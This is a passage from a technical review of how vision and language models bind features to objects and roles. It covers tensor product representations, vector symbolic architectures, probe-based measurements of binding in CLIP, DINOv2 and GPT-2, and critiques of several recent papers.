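This structure helps to explain why a simple remedy for CLIP's failure with captions works. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the caption vectors by one learned matrix and left the encoders unchanged. Accuracy on swapped captions rose from 58 to 95 per cent for the coloured shapes. If pictures and captions are both sums of object vectors, the matrix only has to map each object's caption vector to its image vector. With 24 objects and 768-dimensional vectors, one matrix can fit a separate mapping for every object. The improvement was smaller, from 62 to 74 per cent, on one benchmark of real photographs with swapped captions, where the variety of objects is far larger.

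### Predicting objects that are new

Besides being a sum of object vectors, a TPR needs a rule that builds each object's vector from its features. To look for such a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of each object's features. They tested it on scenes containing only objects missing from its training data, and applied probes trained on the real vectors to the predicted ones. They counted a scene as correct only if the probes scored every object in it higher than every absent object.

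The predictions usually contained the right features but rarely the right objects. For CLIP's images, the best network got features right 97% of the time and objects 17% of the time. The figures were 100% and 21% for captions, and 100% and 10% for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without captions. Two other prediction methods did no better. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP comes close to memorising a separate vector for each object, in which case its image and text encoders would share no rule for representing new objects.

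The test may be somewhat unfair to CLIP. The predictor minimises squared error, and only about a tenth of the variation depends on how features combine, so getting that part wrong adds little to the loss. Uselis and colleagues also acknowledge that complexity depends on the kind of predictor used. A rule could exist that none of their methods found.

They next trained pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes. One encoder read a scene of up to two objects as a sequence of feature tokens, and the other read a query for a feature or an object. Each produced one vector of 512 numbers. Training included 10 to 90 per cent of the objects that the features could form, and the test scenes contained only objects absent from training.

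With enough training objects, the networks generalised almost perfectly. When 400 objects were possible, they needed to see about half. With 2,500 or more, 30 to 40 per cent was enough. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance at 30 per cent to nearly perfect at 40 per cent. Similar experiments with pictures instead of tokens gave the same overall result.

Besides coverage, these networks differed from CLIP in that their training included wrong answers made by swapping features between objects, which directly rewarded binding. CLIP could do well on most of its training data by matching bags of features. The experiments establish that transformers can learn systematic binding in one vector, but not that more data alone would have made CLIP do so.

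### A product across both objects

To find the form of the rule, Uselis and colleagues fitted three formulas to the scene vectors. Let the first object have colour a₁ and shape b₁, and the second have colour a₂ and shape b₂. The formulas are

Additive: A = u(a₁) + u(b₁) + u(a₂) + u(b₂)
Per-object products: A + v₁(a₁)⊙v₁(b₁) + v₂(a₂)⊙v₂(b₂)
Global product: A + v₁(a₁)⊙v₁(b₁)⊙v₂(a₂)⊙v₂(b₂).

Here u and v are learned vectors, ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, and each feature has one v for the first object and another for the second. The additive formula predicted features well but necessarily failed on new objects. Both formulas with products succeeded to some degree, and the global product did best, especially with many possible objects. The two product formulas have the same number of learned vectors, so the global product's better results are not due to extra parameters.

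Uselis and colleagues then fitted the global product to about 500 networks trained with different settings. The better a network generalised to new objects, the better the formula predicted its vectors. Any formula capable of binding would show some correlation of this kind, because no formula can predict a systematic pattern in a network that has none. The comparison between formulas is therefore stronger evidence for multiplication than this correlation. On CLIP and DINOv2, the global product got almost no new objects right.

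The per-object formula is a sum of bound pairs, like the scenes in a VSA, but the global product is not. Suppose all the entries of v are +1 or −1, so that every vector is its own inverse. Multiplying the global product by v₁(square) leaves

v₁(red)⊙v₂(blue)⊙v₂(circle),

which looks nothing like red. To recover the colour of the square, one would have to know the colour and shape of the other object as well. Nor could one remove an object by subtraction.

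The global product also depends on the order of the objects. If v₁ and v₂ were the same, exchanging red and blue would leave the product unchanged, because multiplication ignores order. The product preserves the pairing because v₁(red) means "red in the first object". The formula thus binds each feature to a position and then multiplies the results together.

It can partly imitate a sum of pairs. If each v is 1 plus a small vector, and the four small vectors are r, s, b and c for red, square, blue and circle, then

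(1 + r)(1 + s)(1 + b)(1 + c) = 1 + r + s + b + c + rs + bc + rb + rc + sb + sc + …

This includes the bound pairs rs and bc and products of features from different objects, such as rc. The dots stand for products of three or four features. The per-object formula can produce the bound pairs without the cross-object products, so its poorer fit suggests that the networks mix features across objects. The scenes had at most two objects, so the networks had little need to avoid this mixing.

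CLIP and the networks trained from scratch therefore each share a different property with a TPR. CLIP represents a scene approximately as a sum of its objects, but no simple rule seems to produce the object representations. The networks trained from scratch use a multiplicative rule, but that rule is not best described as a sum of separately bound objects.

### Binding information in bits

Both of these lines of research use scenes with very few objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much binding survives in crowded scenes. Each picture contained 18 coloured shapes, chosen from the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. The six colours and six shapes varied from picture to picture and came from sets of eight.

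Let Z be the network's vector, O the list of which objects are present, and F the list of which features are present. The measure is the information that Z gives about O beyond what it gives about F. Since the objects determine the features, this is

I(O; Z | F) = [H(O) − H(O|Z)] − [H(F) − H(F|Z)],

where H is uncertainty in bits. The two terms that depend on Z have to come from probes. A probe's average prediction loss cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so better probes give closer estimates.

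For example, the objects in a test picture have 39.9 bits of uncertainty, which a quadratic probe reduces to 22.0, a gain of 17.9 bits. The features have 7.0 bits of uncertainty, which a quadratic probe reduces to 1.6, a gain of 5.4 bits. The difference between the two gains, 12.5 bits, is binding information. This is 37.9 per cent of the maximum possible 32.9 bits.

Huang and colleagues applied the measure to DINOv2-Large. This model has patch tokens and a summary token that collects information about the whole picture. The attention probe in the last row selects which patches to read.

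| Vectors | Probe | Binding information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 12.5 bits | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

When an object was present, the attention probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch that contained it. The patches thus keep the objects apart much as words do in a language model. When a single vector must hold the whole scene, more than half of the binding information is missing, or at least cannot be decoded. In a related test with up to seven colours and shapes, which used the summary token and the average of the patches, the share was 47.7 per cent for CLIP and 41.8 per cent for DINOv2. This supports the view that CLIP fails with swapped captions for some reason other than a lack of binding information in its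 image vectors.

The linear figure of 0.8 per cent is a little too low. In all three summary-token rows, Huang and colleagues subtract the 5.4 bits of feature information found by the quadratic probe. A linear probe finds only 2.6 bits about features, and subtracting that amount would raise the linear share to about 9 per cent, though the gap between linear and quadratic probes would still be large.

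A more serious concern is that the measure controls for which features are present but not for how many objects have each one. A vector that records five red objects and four square ones narrows down the possible scenes without binding any features together. By a rough calculation, exact counts for every colour and shape would supply about 20 of the 32.9 bits, more than any probe found in the summary token. The poor linear result makes it less likely that counts explain everything, because a linear probe could also use them if the token encoded them linearly. Controlling for counts as well would settle the question.

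### What a quadratic probe detects

It is tempting to read the success of quadratic probes as evidence that the summary token multiplies colours by shapes. The algebra suggests the opposite. If a scene is a sum of colour⊗shape pairs, a linear probe can find each pair. In the earlier worked example, with red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0.6, 0.8), the dual of red is (−0.2, 0.6) and the dual of square is (1, −0.75). Their outer product gives the probe's weights:

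rows (−0.2, 0.15) and (0.6, −0.45).

The scene with a red square and a blue circle has the table with rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8). The probe's weights have rows (−0.2, 0.15) and (0.6, −0.45). Multiplying each table entry by its matching weight and adding the results gives −0.56 + 0.36 + 1.56 − 0.36 = 1. The same weights give 0 for the scene with a blue square and a red circle. The network already did the multiplication that binds color to shape when it formed the vector, so the probe only needs to compute a weighted sum.

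The need for a quadratic probe counts against a clean colour⊗shape code, because each probe here looks for a known colour and a known shape. Eight colours and eight shapes form only 64 pairs, and the summary token has 1,024 numbers, so each pair could easily have its own direction, which a linear probe could read. Unbinding can require a quadratic operation when the role is unknown, as with the probes of Dawlah and colleagues.

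A different code would require exactly such a probe. Suppose that the network gives each object a tag and binds the colour and the shape to it separately, so that the vector contains the two tables

C = red⊗t₁ + blue⊗t₂
S = square⊗t₁ + circle⊗t₂.

One linear operation retrieves the tag of red from C, and another retrieves the tag of square from S. The test is quadratic because it takes the dot product of the two results, which is large if the tags match. If the tags vary from scene to scene, a linear probe learns nothing, because red is equally likely to have either tag whether or not the square is red.

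Huang and colleagues tested a probe of this form. Its score is

(U x)·(V x),

where x is the summary vector (together with the labels of the objects already checked), U depends only on the colour and V only on the shape. Although all red objects had to share one U and all squares one V, the loss rose by just 2.4 bits compared with a separate quadratic probe for every pair. By the same calculation as before, this leaves about 31 per cent of the binding information. Something close to a single rule thus covers the 64 pairs.

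Huang and colleagues describe this as a conjunctive encoding of objects. The form of the probe suggests that the conjunction takes place through object tags, but nobody has yet tested this by intervention. If this is right, the summary token contains tensor products that bind features to objects rather than colours to shapes. Gayler's vector for each individual star served the same purpose as these tags.

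An object's location would be a natural tag. To test this, one could move the red square elsewhere in the picture and check whether U x for red and V x for square change together. Swapping the tags of two colours should also swap the shapes that the probe pairs with them.

Uselis and colleagues report that linear probes on a smaller DINOv2 model identified the objects in 92 per cent of simpler, two-object scenes. The inference has to account for this result, which should be impossible if the code consisted only of varying tags. The vectors may contain weak traces of specific pairs as well as tags, and these traces may become unreadable when 18 objects overlap. A nonlinear probe could also outperform a linear one on a heavily compressed colour⊗shape code, because it can use one object to help interpret the interference from another.

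### Patches that share an object

If the summary token does use object tags, it could take them from the patches. Li and colleagues found a signal in DINOv2 that shows whether two patches belong to the same object. The signal is weaker in models trained in other ways, so the transformer architecture alone is evidently not enough to produce a strong one. Their quadratic probe reached 90.2 per cent accuracy for DINOv2, 84.2 per cent for a model trained to classify pictures, and 82.9 per cent for CLIP. It reached only 76.3 per cent for a model trained to fill in missing patches, not far above the 72.6 per cent for always answering "different".

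Li and colleagues also shuffled the binding part of DINOv2's vectors among the patches of each picture. A retrained output layer's overlap score for marking out individual objects then fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. The shuffle may have damaged other information in the same directions, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that binding causes the better performance.

In a VSA, the designer decides which features belong to an object, but a vision transformer has to work this out from the picture. One possible cue is an edge that continues smoothly from one patch to the next. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested this cue with pictures of two identical blobs, so neither colour nor shape could distinguish them. They trained the same kind of quadratic probe on intact blobs, then rotated or swapped the patches to break up the outlines. The probes usually did better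 on intact blobs across the seven models tested, but they stayed far above chance on scrambled ones, so the models must also use other cues, such as how close two patches are.

Tartaglini and Lepori then identified attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when the outline continues into it. Disabling the five most sensitive heads before a given layer often reduced the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. These heads seem to help determine which patches receive the same tag, but the experiments do not show how the tag is written.

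## Does vector symbolic vocabulary help or mislead interpretation?

Researchers could report most of the findings so far without mentioning VSAs. An added tag or an order index works the same way whether or not they call it binding. But the vocabulary influences which experiments they run next and which properties they assume.

### What a list of features leaves out

The argument for the vocabulary starts from the fact that the usual way of describing a model's vectors can miss how concepts are related. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors that each stand for one concept. The sparse autoencoder, a popular tool based on this idea, is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few of them. If the dictionary has features for "duck", "capybara" and "perched", their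 sum is the same whichever animal is on top. Wattenberg and Viégas, who use these animals as an example, called in 2024 for more research on how networks combine features into relations.

The example shows only that features for single items are not enough. A dictionary could also contain one feature for "duck on top" and another for "duck underneath", and the list would then distinguish the two scenes. So the argument also depends on the premise that such features share a structure that the list doesn't record.

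Wattenberg and Viégas describe how this could happen. Suppose that an attention head multiplies the previous token's features y by a matrix A and adds them to the current token's features x, so that the vector becomes

z = x + Ay.

If a transformer marks a concept as belonging to the previous token by multiplying its feature vector v by a matrix A, the concept has two feature vectors, v for the current token and Av for the previous one. If A is something like a random rotation, the two are nearly at right angles, and a sparse autoencoder will learn them as separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. If the network instead binds the features of two tokens by a compressed tensor product, m features could produce up to m² combinations, many of them too rare for an autoencoder to find.

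Echoes could mislead people who use probes to control a model. Suppose v is a feature for toxic content, and someone trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless function word. The probe may learn only the echo, Av, because the toxic word came earlier. It would predict toxic output well, but subtracting Av might hardly reduce the toxicity if the next word depends mostly on v. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for controlling it, and they suggest echoes as a possible explanation.

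Role–filler terms fit this case well. Toxicity is the filler, "current token" and "previous token" are the roles, and v and Av are the same filler in two roles. If this description is right, a single matrix should map many features to their echoes. We would have no reason to expect such a matrix if the features were unrelated. Wattenberg and Viégas propose looking for one, and finding it would also help organise a large dictionary.

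The last premise, that the vocabulary suggests good experiments, has the best support. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject and leaving a word–role pair out of a fit are both ideas that come directly from thinking in roles and fillers, and both experiments could have failed. McCoy and colleagues point out that their role edits in GPT-OSS cannot have worked by changing a built-in position vector, because the model's rotary encoding never adds one to the residual stream.

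However, these experiments can be described using only the words "role" and "filler". They don't depend on circular convolution, random vectors or a cleanup memory. Wattenberg and Viégas treat VSAs as just one group of mechanisms, alongside sums of the form Ax + By and references between tokens such as pointers and tags. They call the evidence for VSAs in real networks mixed. They also warn that an autoencoder may miss tags, because a tag that changes from text to text has no stable meaning for a feature to capture.

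### Four methods rebuilt from a tensor product

The most ambitious use of the vocabulary is *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, by Zhang Enyan and R. Thomas McCoy. They argue that four standard interpretation methods work because the vectors under study are linearly transformed TPRs. To show this, they fitted TPRs to several networks and rebuilt each method from the fit.

The small networks copy or reverse lists of six numbers. The larger ones are three language models and three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. All six read sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", made from 77 occupations and five verbs, with subject, verb and object as the roles. The fits explained 90 to 94 per cent of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and 64 to 74 per cent of the variation in the language models' vectors at the full stop. In the small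 networks, replacing the real vector with the fitted one left the output correct 99.97 per cent of the time.

Analogies were the simplest method to rebuild. The usual method takes the vector for "the doctor will see the patient", subtracts the vector for "the doctor will help the student", and adds the vector for "the lawyer will help the student". The result should be close to the vector for "the lawyer will see the patient". In a tensor product representation (TPR), the subtracted and added vectors differ only in their subject, so the fitted TPR can supply that change directly. This worked at least as well as the usual method and required one run of the network instead of three.

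A linear probe for the subject is a form of unbinding. Zhang and McCoy invert W to recover the table of products, multiply it by the dual of the subject role, and compare the result with the known fillers. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one probe that needs no further training. A sparse autoencoder can be derived the same way, with one feature for each filler-role pair, such as "actor as subject".

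The table compares some of the rebuilt tools with trained ones. Feature quality is the chance that a feature is more active in a sentence that contains its concept than in one that doesn't.

| Tool and network | Measure | Trained | Rebuilt from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject probe, EmbeddingGemma | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100% |
| Subject probe, ModernBERT | Accuracy | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| First-number probe, gated network that reverses lists | Accuracy | 58.7% | 57.3% |
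| Sparse autoencoder, GPT-OSS | Feature quality | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ModernBERT | Feature quality | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ModernBERT | Variation explained | 98.0% | 92.9% |

The higher feature quality of the rebuilt autoencoders is unsurprising because Zhang and McCoy specified which concepts to represent, whereas the trained autoencoders in the table had to learn their features.

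The fourth method is activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. The correct next word after the prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" is "linguist". If the prompt begins with "the actor" instead, copying in the right vector from the first run restores the answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy fitted new TPRs, one for each layer, and used them to calculate the difference between the two runs. They then compared how much real and calculated patches restored the answer at each layer and token. The correlation was at least 0.9998 in all three language models.

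### What the four reconstructions require

These results are less specific to tensor products than they appear. The patching fits used 128 filler dimensions for 82 words and four role dimensions for three roles. By the earlier derivation, an equation with this many dimensions can assign an unrelated vector to each of the 159 word-role pairs (each occupation can be a subject or an object, and each verb has one role). The other fits in the work also have enough dimensions to do this. Zhang and McCoy used more role dimensions than roles because unbinding requires independent roles, but this choice also gives each role its own map.

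A much weaker hypothesis would therefore explain all four reconstructions. Suppose that a network's vector is simply

h = b + v(subject, actor) + v(verb, see) + v(object, chef),

where every v is a separate learned vector with no internal structure. Analogies work because the unchanged vectors cancel. A sparse autoencoder needs one feature for each v, and a calculated patch is the difference between two of them. If the 159 vectors are independent, a linear probe can read out each one.

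Zhang and McCoy note that the rebuilt probes for different positions share one set of filler vectors, and suggest that trained probes may also rely on shared filler representations. But if the filler vectors are independent, W can still map the same filler to unrelated vectors in different roles, so sharing filler vectors in the equation doesn't show that the network shares filler representations. They reject the hypothesis that each word-position pair has its own vector because a language has far too many such pairs. That argument is good for language models in general, but weak for a set of sentences with 159 pairs.

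The patching result is even weaker evidence. In a language model, the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at "linguist" is identical in every prompt that begins "the linguist". A table of 77 vectors would perfectly predict the effect of changing it, however the model encodes sentences. In later layers, patching is effective at the last token instead, where the model is about to output the subject. The important part of the difference there probably also depends on little besides the subject. The near-perfect correlation mainly shows that changing one word has a consistent effect.

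A fit that could use a lookup table may still capture something more regular, and testing it on new pairs shows whether it does. Zhang and McCoy run this test in an appendix for the small networks and the embedding models. For the small networks, they left out one number at each position, such as 2 in first place and 7 in second, and tested the fit on lists with at least one of these pairs. The decoder produced the right output 94 per cent of the time, averaged over six networks.

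This is less impressive against the 1/n! baseline that McCoy and colleagues used for lists with n new pairs. With one new pair the baseline is 100 per cent, because only one number and one place are left over. If the test lists were random apart from containing a held-out pair, a rough calculation suggests that about 88 per cent of them had exactly one such pair, which would make the average baseline about 93 per cent. The two plain recurrent networks clearly beat it, with 100 per cent on both tasks. The two networks with long short-term memory (LSTM), a gated design, scored 96 and 95 per cent, and the two gated recurrent units (GRUs) scored 82 and 91. The baseline assumes that a lookup table can carry out this elimination, although it has no obvious way to do so. Even so, lists with several new pairs would have given a much clearer answer.

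For the embedding models, Zhang and McCoy left seven nouns out of the subject role and seven others out of the object role when fitting. The fits explained 95 per cent of the variation in sentences with these noun-role pairs, compared with 97 per cent for familiar ones, so they evidently generalised to the new pairs. But a vector that mostly recorded which nouns were present, regardless of role, could also score highly, because word order might account for only the remaining 5 per cent. A better test would check whether the predicted vector is closer to the correct sentence than to the same sentence with its nouns swapped.

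The appendix doesn't test the language models used for patching. The held-out tests by McCoy and colleagues partly fill this gap, so the case for shared structure in language models depends on those tests rather than on the four reconstructions. However, an additive code of word plus role would also pass the held-out tests.

### Translating a model into a VSA

Some researchers apply VSAs to language models more directly. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained a network to translate a model's vectors into a code of the kind that Gayler introduced. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all +1 or −1. The code for the analogy "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso" is then

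denmark⊙krone + mexico⊙peso,

with every entry of the sum cut back to +1 or −1.

The language model read the analogy without its last word. Bronzini and colleagues compressed the last token's vectors from the upper half of the layers into one vector. They then trained a network with 55 to 71 million parameters to produce the full code from that vector. Multiplying the network's output by "mexico" should give something close to "peso". On analogies worded differently, such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", this recovered the right word 83 per cent of the time on average across six models.

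On test examples in the original format, the output had an average cosine of 0.88 with the correct code, against 0.50 for a control with shuffled inputs. A network would also get 0.50 by ignoring its input and always answering −1. A sum of two random signs is positive a quarter of the time, so if ties count as −1, this answer is right for three quarters of the entries and the cosine is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The real probe scored higher than this, so it uses information from the language model.

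It is less clear that this information includes the answer. The test analogies used the same word pairs as the training analogies, so a probe with tens of millions of parameters could have memorised the pairs. It could then detect "Mexico" in the model's vector and supply "peso" itself. Llama 4 Scout, for example, gave the correct next word only 8 per cent of the time. When the answer wasn't among the model's five most likely next tokens, the probe still found it, along with "Mexico" or its equivalent, in 70 per cent of cases. Bronzini and colleagues infer that the model often represents an answer but fails to output it, partly because it tends to predict a space first, but a probe that had memorised the pairs would produce the same result.

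The two controls, shuffling the inputs and unbinding the code with unrelated concepts, don't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative to test the probe on word pairs it wasn't trained on, or to train a second probe on arbitrary pairs, such as Mexico and the krone. If the second probe did equally well, we could infer little about the language model from the recovered word.

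Neither test would show whether the language model itself uses a VSA. The researchers built the multiplication into the code they designed, and a network could presumably learn to translate the same information into slots instead. Bronzini and colleagues mainly claim that a VSA can express the features in a model's vectors, which is a claim about the output format. They acknowledge that a one-way translation rules out causal tests, although they report separate steering experiments with a two-way design. In their other main experiment, on question answering, the codes are sums of concepts with no bound pairs.

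### Reading GPT-2 as a VSA

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) examined the weights of the smallest GPT-2 and concluded that its layers pass information to each other by adding and binding nearly orthogonal vectors. By binding they mean multiplying a vector by a matrix. In Mc₁ + c₂, for example, the matrix M marks c₁ as the first item of a pair.

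To support this, they showed that the word embeddings and many of the model's matrices consist of nearly perpendicular vectors. But large random matrices have the same property, so an untrained GPT-2 would probably pass this test too. The definition of binding is also so broad that every layer of an ordinary neural network would count, because every layer multiplies vectors by matrices.

Knittel and colleagues also tried to explain individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. A neuron responds when its input resembles its weights, and they approximated those weights by adding up the embeddings of selected words. In the first layer, more than 80 per cent of neurons had weights with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to such a sum, which in some cases also included vectors written by attention heads. One neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.69 to a sum of embeddings of mostly male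 first names.

Knittel and colleagues do not report how these figures compare with chance. GPT-2 has about 50,000 word embeddings of 768 numbers each. If they were random, the 40 that best matched an arbitrary vector would each have a cosine of only about 0.12 with it, but their sum would have a cosine of about 0.6. Knittel and colleagues ran a more restricted search, so its chance level would be lower, but the 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing that level.

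Other details are more convincing. The words in a sum often have related meanings, such as "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said". One neuron in the second layer matched a combination of just two first-layer neurons with a similarity of 0.91, which is too close to be a coincidence. Switching off a neuron in a later layer lowered the model's score for "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". These results support the view that layers write and read along shared directions, which the linear representation hypothesis also predicts. None of them tests whether GPT-2 represents which item belongs with which. Knittel and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

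### When every read counts as unbinding

In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar goes further and interprets every attention head as performing soft unbinding. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. It attributes failures such as confusing two variables to an "approximation gap", in which keys overlap, attention spreads over too many tokens, or roles and fillers mix.

This account fits any outcome, since it can explain any answer, right or wrong, by how well the model's heads unbind. Even a head that always copies the previous token, or one that averages all tokens equally, counts as unbinding. Because the description applies to every possible head, we cannot use it to learn what a particular head does.

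Dhayalkar's description of the residual stream as a superposition of bound pairs also has a problem. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, and the keys affect only the weights. If the keys are the roles, the head adds fillers to the stream without their roles. The head's output matrix could mark the fillers with a role, as in Ax + By, but that role would be the head that copied them, not the key.

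Dhayalkar proposes tests that could make the claim more definite. One is to edit several role–filler pairs into a vector and measure how accuracy falls as their number and similarity increase. Another is to fit convolution or a fixed permutation to what a head does. Dhayalkar also predicts that models whose heads score higher on such measures will reason more consistently. It would count against the claim if they didn't, or if VSA operations fitted heads no better than an arbitrary matrix.

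### What the words imply

The terms' associations can mislead even a careful researcher. For example, "binding" may suggest that role vectors are orthogonal, although language models represent neighbouring positions by similar vectors. Smolensky's formula for intrusions also covers non-orthogonal roles, but applying it requires measuring the angles between them.

The word "unbinding" suggests that binding has an inverse. In Zhang and McCoy's small networks, the table of products has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, while the network's vector usually has only 256 numbers. Zhang and McCoy therefore used an approximate inverse and searched a huge range of settings for the best one. They say they have no principled explanation for why this inverse often works.

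Unbinding sometimes worked poorly. In the GRU that reverses lists, the rebuilt probes were right 57 per cent of the time for the first number and 100 per cent for the last. In the GRU that copies lists, they were near-perfect for the first four numbers and right 87 to 90 per cent of the time for the last two. The numbers the network outputs first seem easiest to read. The onion code that Csordás and colleagues found would produce this pattern, but the probes may also be at fault. For the first number in the LSTM that reverses lists, the rebuilt probe was right 76 per cent of the time and the trained one 66 per cent, so the trained probe was not the best possible. Substituting fitted vectors in these networks still left almost every output correct, so a TPR can describe a code accurately even when unbinding works poorly.

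Textbook noise formulas can also mislead by overestimating interference. In Plate's scheme, when one vector holds five pairs, a retrieved filler has a cosine of about 0.41 with the original. A researcher who applied this figure to five nouns stored at a full stop would expect heavy interference, but there is none if the model keeps the nouns in separate subspaces. The formulas can also overestimate interference when the roles are learned, as they were in the linear attention models of Schlag and colleagues.

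The vocabulary also suggests one fixed operation that treats all roles alike, whereas the fitted equation allows a different matrix for each role. McCoy and colleagues consider the equation's breadth an advantage because their method will work whichever member of the VSA family the network has learned. This argument is reasonable if the goal is to predict and edit a model's behaviour, but the breadth doesn't help determine how many pairs a vector can hold or whether a particular inverse will work, because members of the family differ on these points.

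### One finding in two vocabularies

Word choice can matter a lot when describing the tag exchange in LLaMA. Feng and Steinhardt made the model swap two people's countries by adding an average difference to one country's vector and subtracting it from the other's.

In VSA terms, the model binds each country to the role "first" or "second", and the edit exchanges the roles. Suppose it does this in the textbook way, by multiplying random vectors. Let first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1), and let the countries be

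France = (1, 1), Thailand = (1, −1), Peru = (−1, 1), Kenya = (−1, −1).

Binding a country's vector to "first" leaves it unchanged, and binding it to "second" reverses the sign of its second entry. Moving a country from first to second therefore changes the vectors for France and Peru by (0, −2) and those for Thailand and Kenya by (0, 2). The average change is (0, 0), so an edit based on the average would do nothing.

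In the other vocabulary, the model adds a tag to each country, and attention searches for the matching tag. The change is then the same for every country, so the average edit works, as it did in LLaMA.

A defender of the VSA description could argue that real country vectors are not random. If they share a large component, multiplying by a role can look like adding a tag, as in the earlier example of Alice and Bob. But this works only if the two roles have similar effects on whatever distinguishes France from Thailand. This defense therefore drops the assumptions that fillers are random and roles are unrelated, and the binding it describes behaves almost like addition.

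The table compares the textbook version with tags that lie along a scale of order.

| Experiment | Multiplied random vectors | Added tags on a scale | Result in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange two pairs with an average difference | No effect | Answers swap | Answers swap |
| Use a new random vector as a tag | Works like any other role | Has little effect | Has little effect |
| Ask about the middle of a long list | Errors spread over all items | Errors fall on nearby items | Many errors fall on nearby items |
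| Add both country vectors together, then ask for one | Country can be recovered | Pairing is lost | Not yet known |

The claim that the model "binds countries to people" could describe either column. The last experiment is the most direct test of VSA-like binding, but a failure might mean only that the model had never learned to read a summed vector, since LLaMA normally keeps the two countries in separate tokens.
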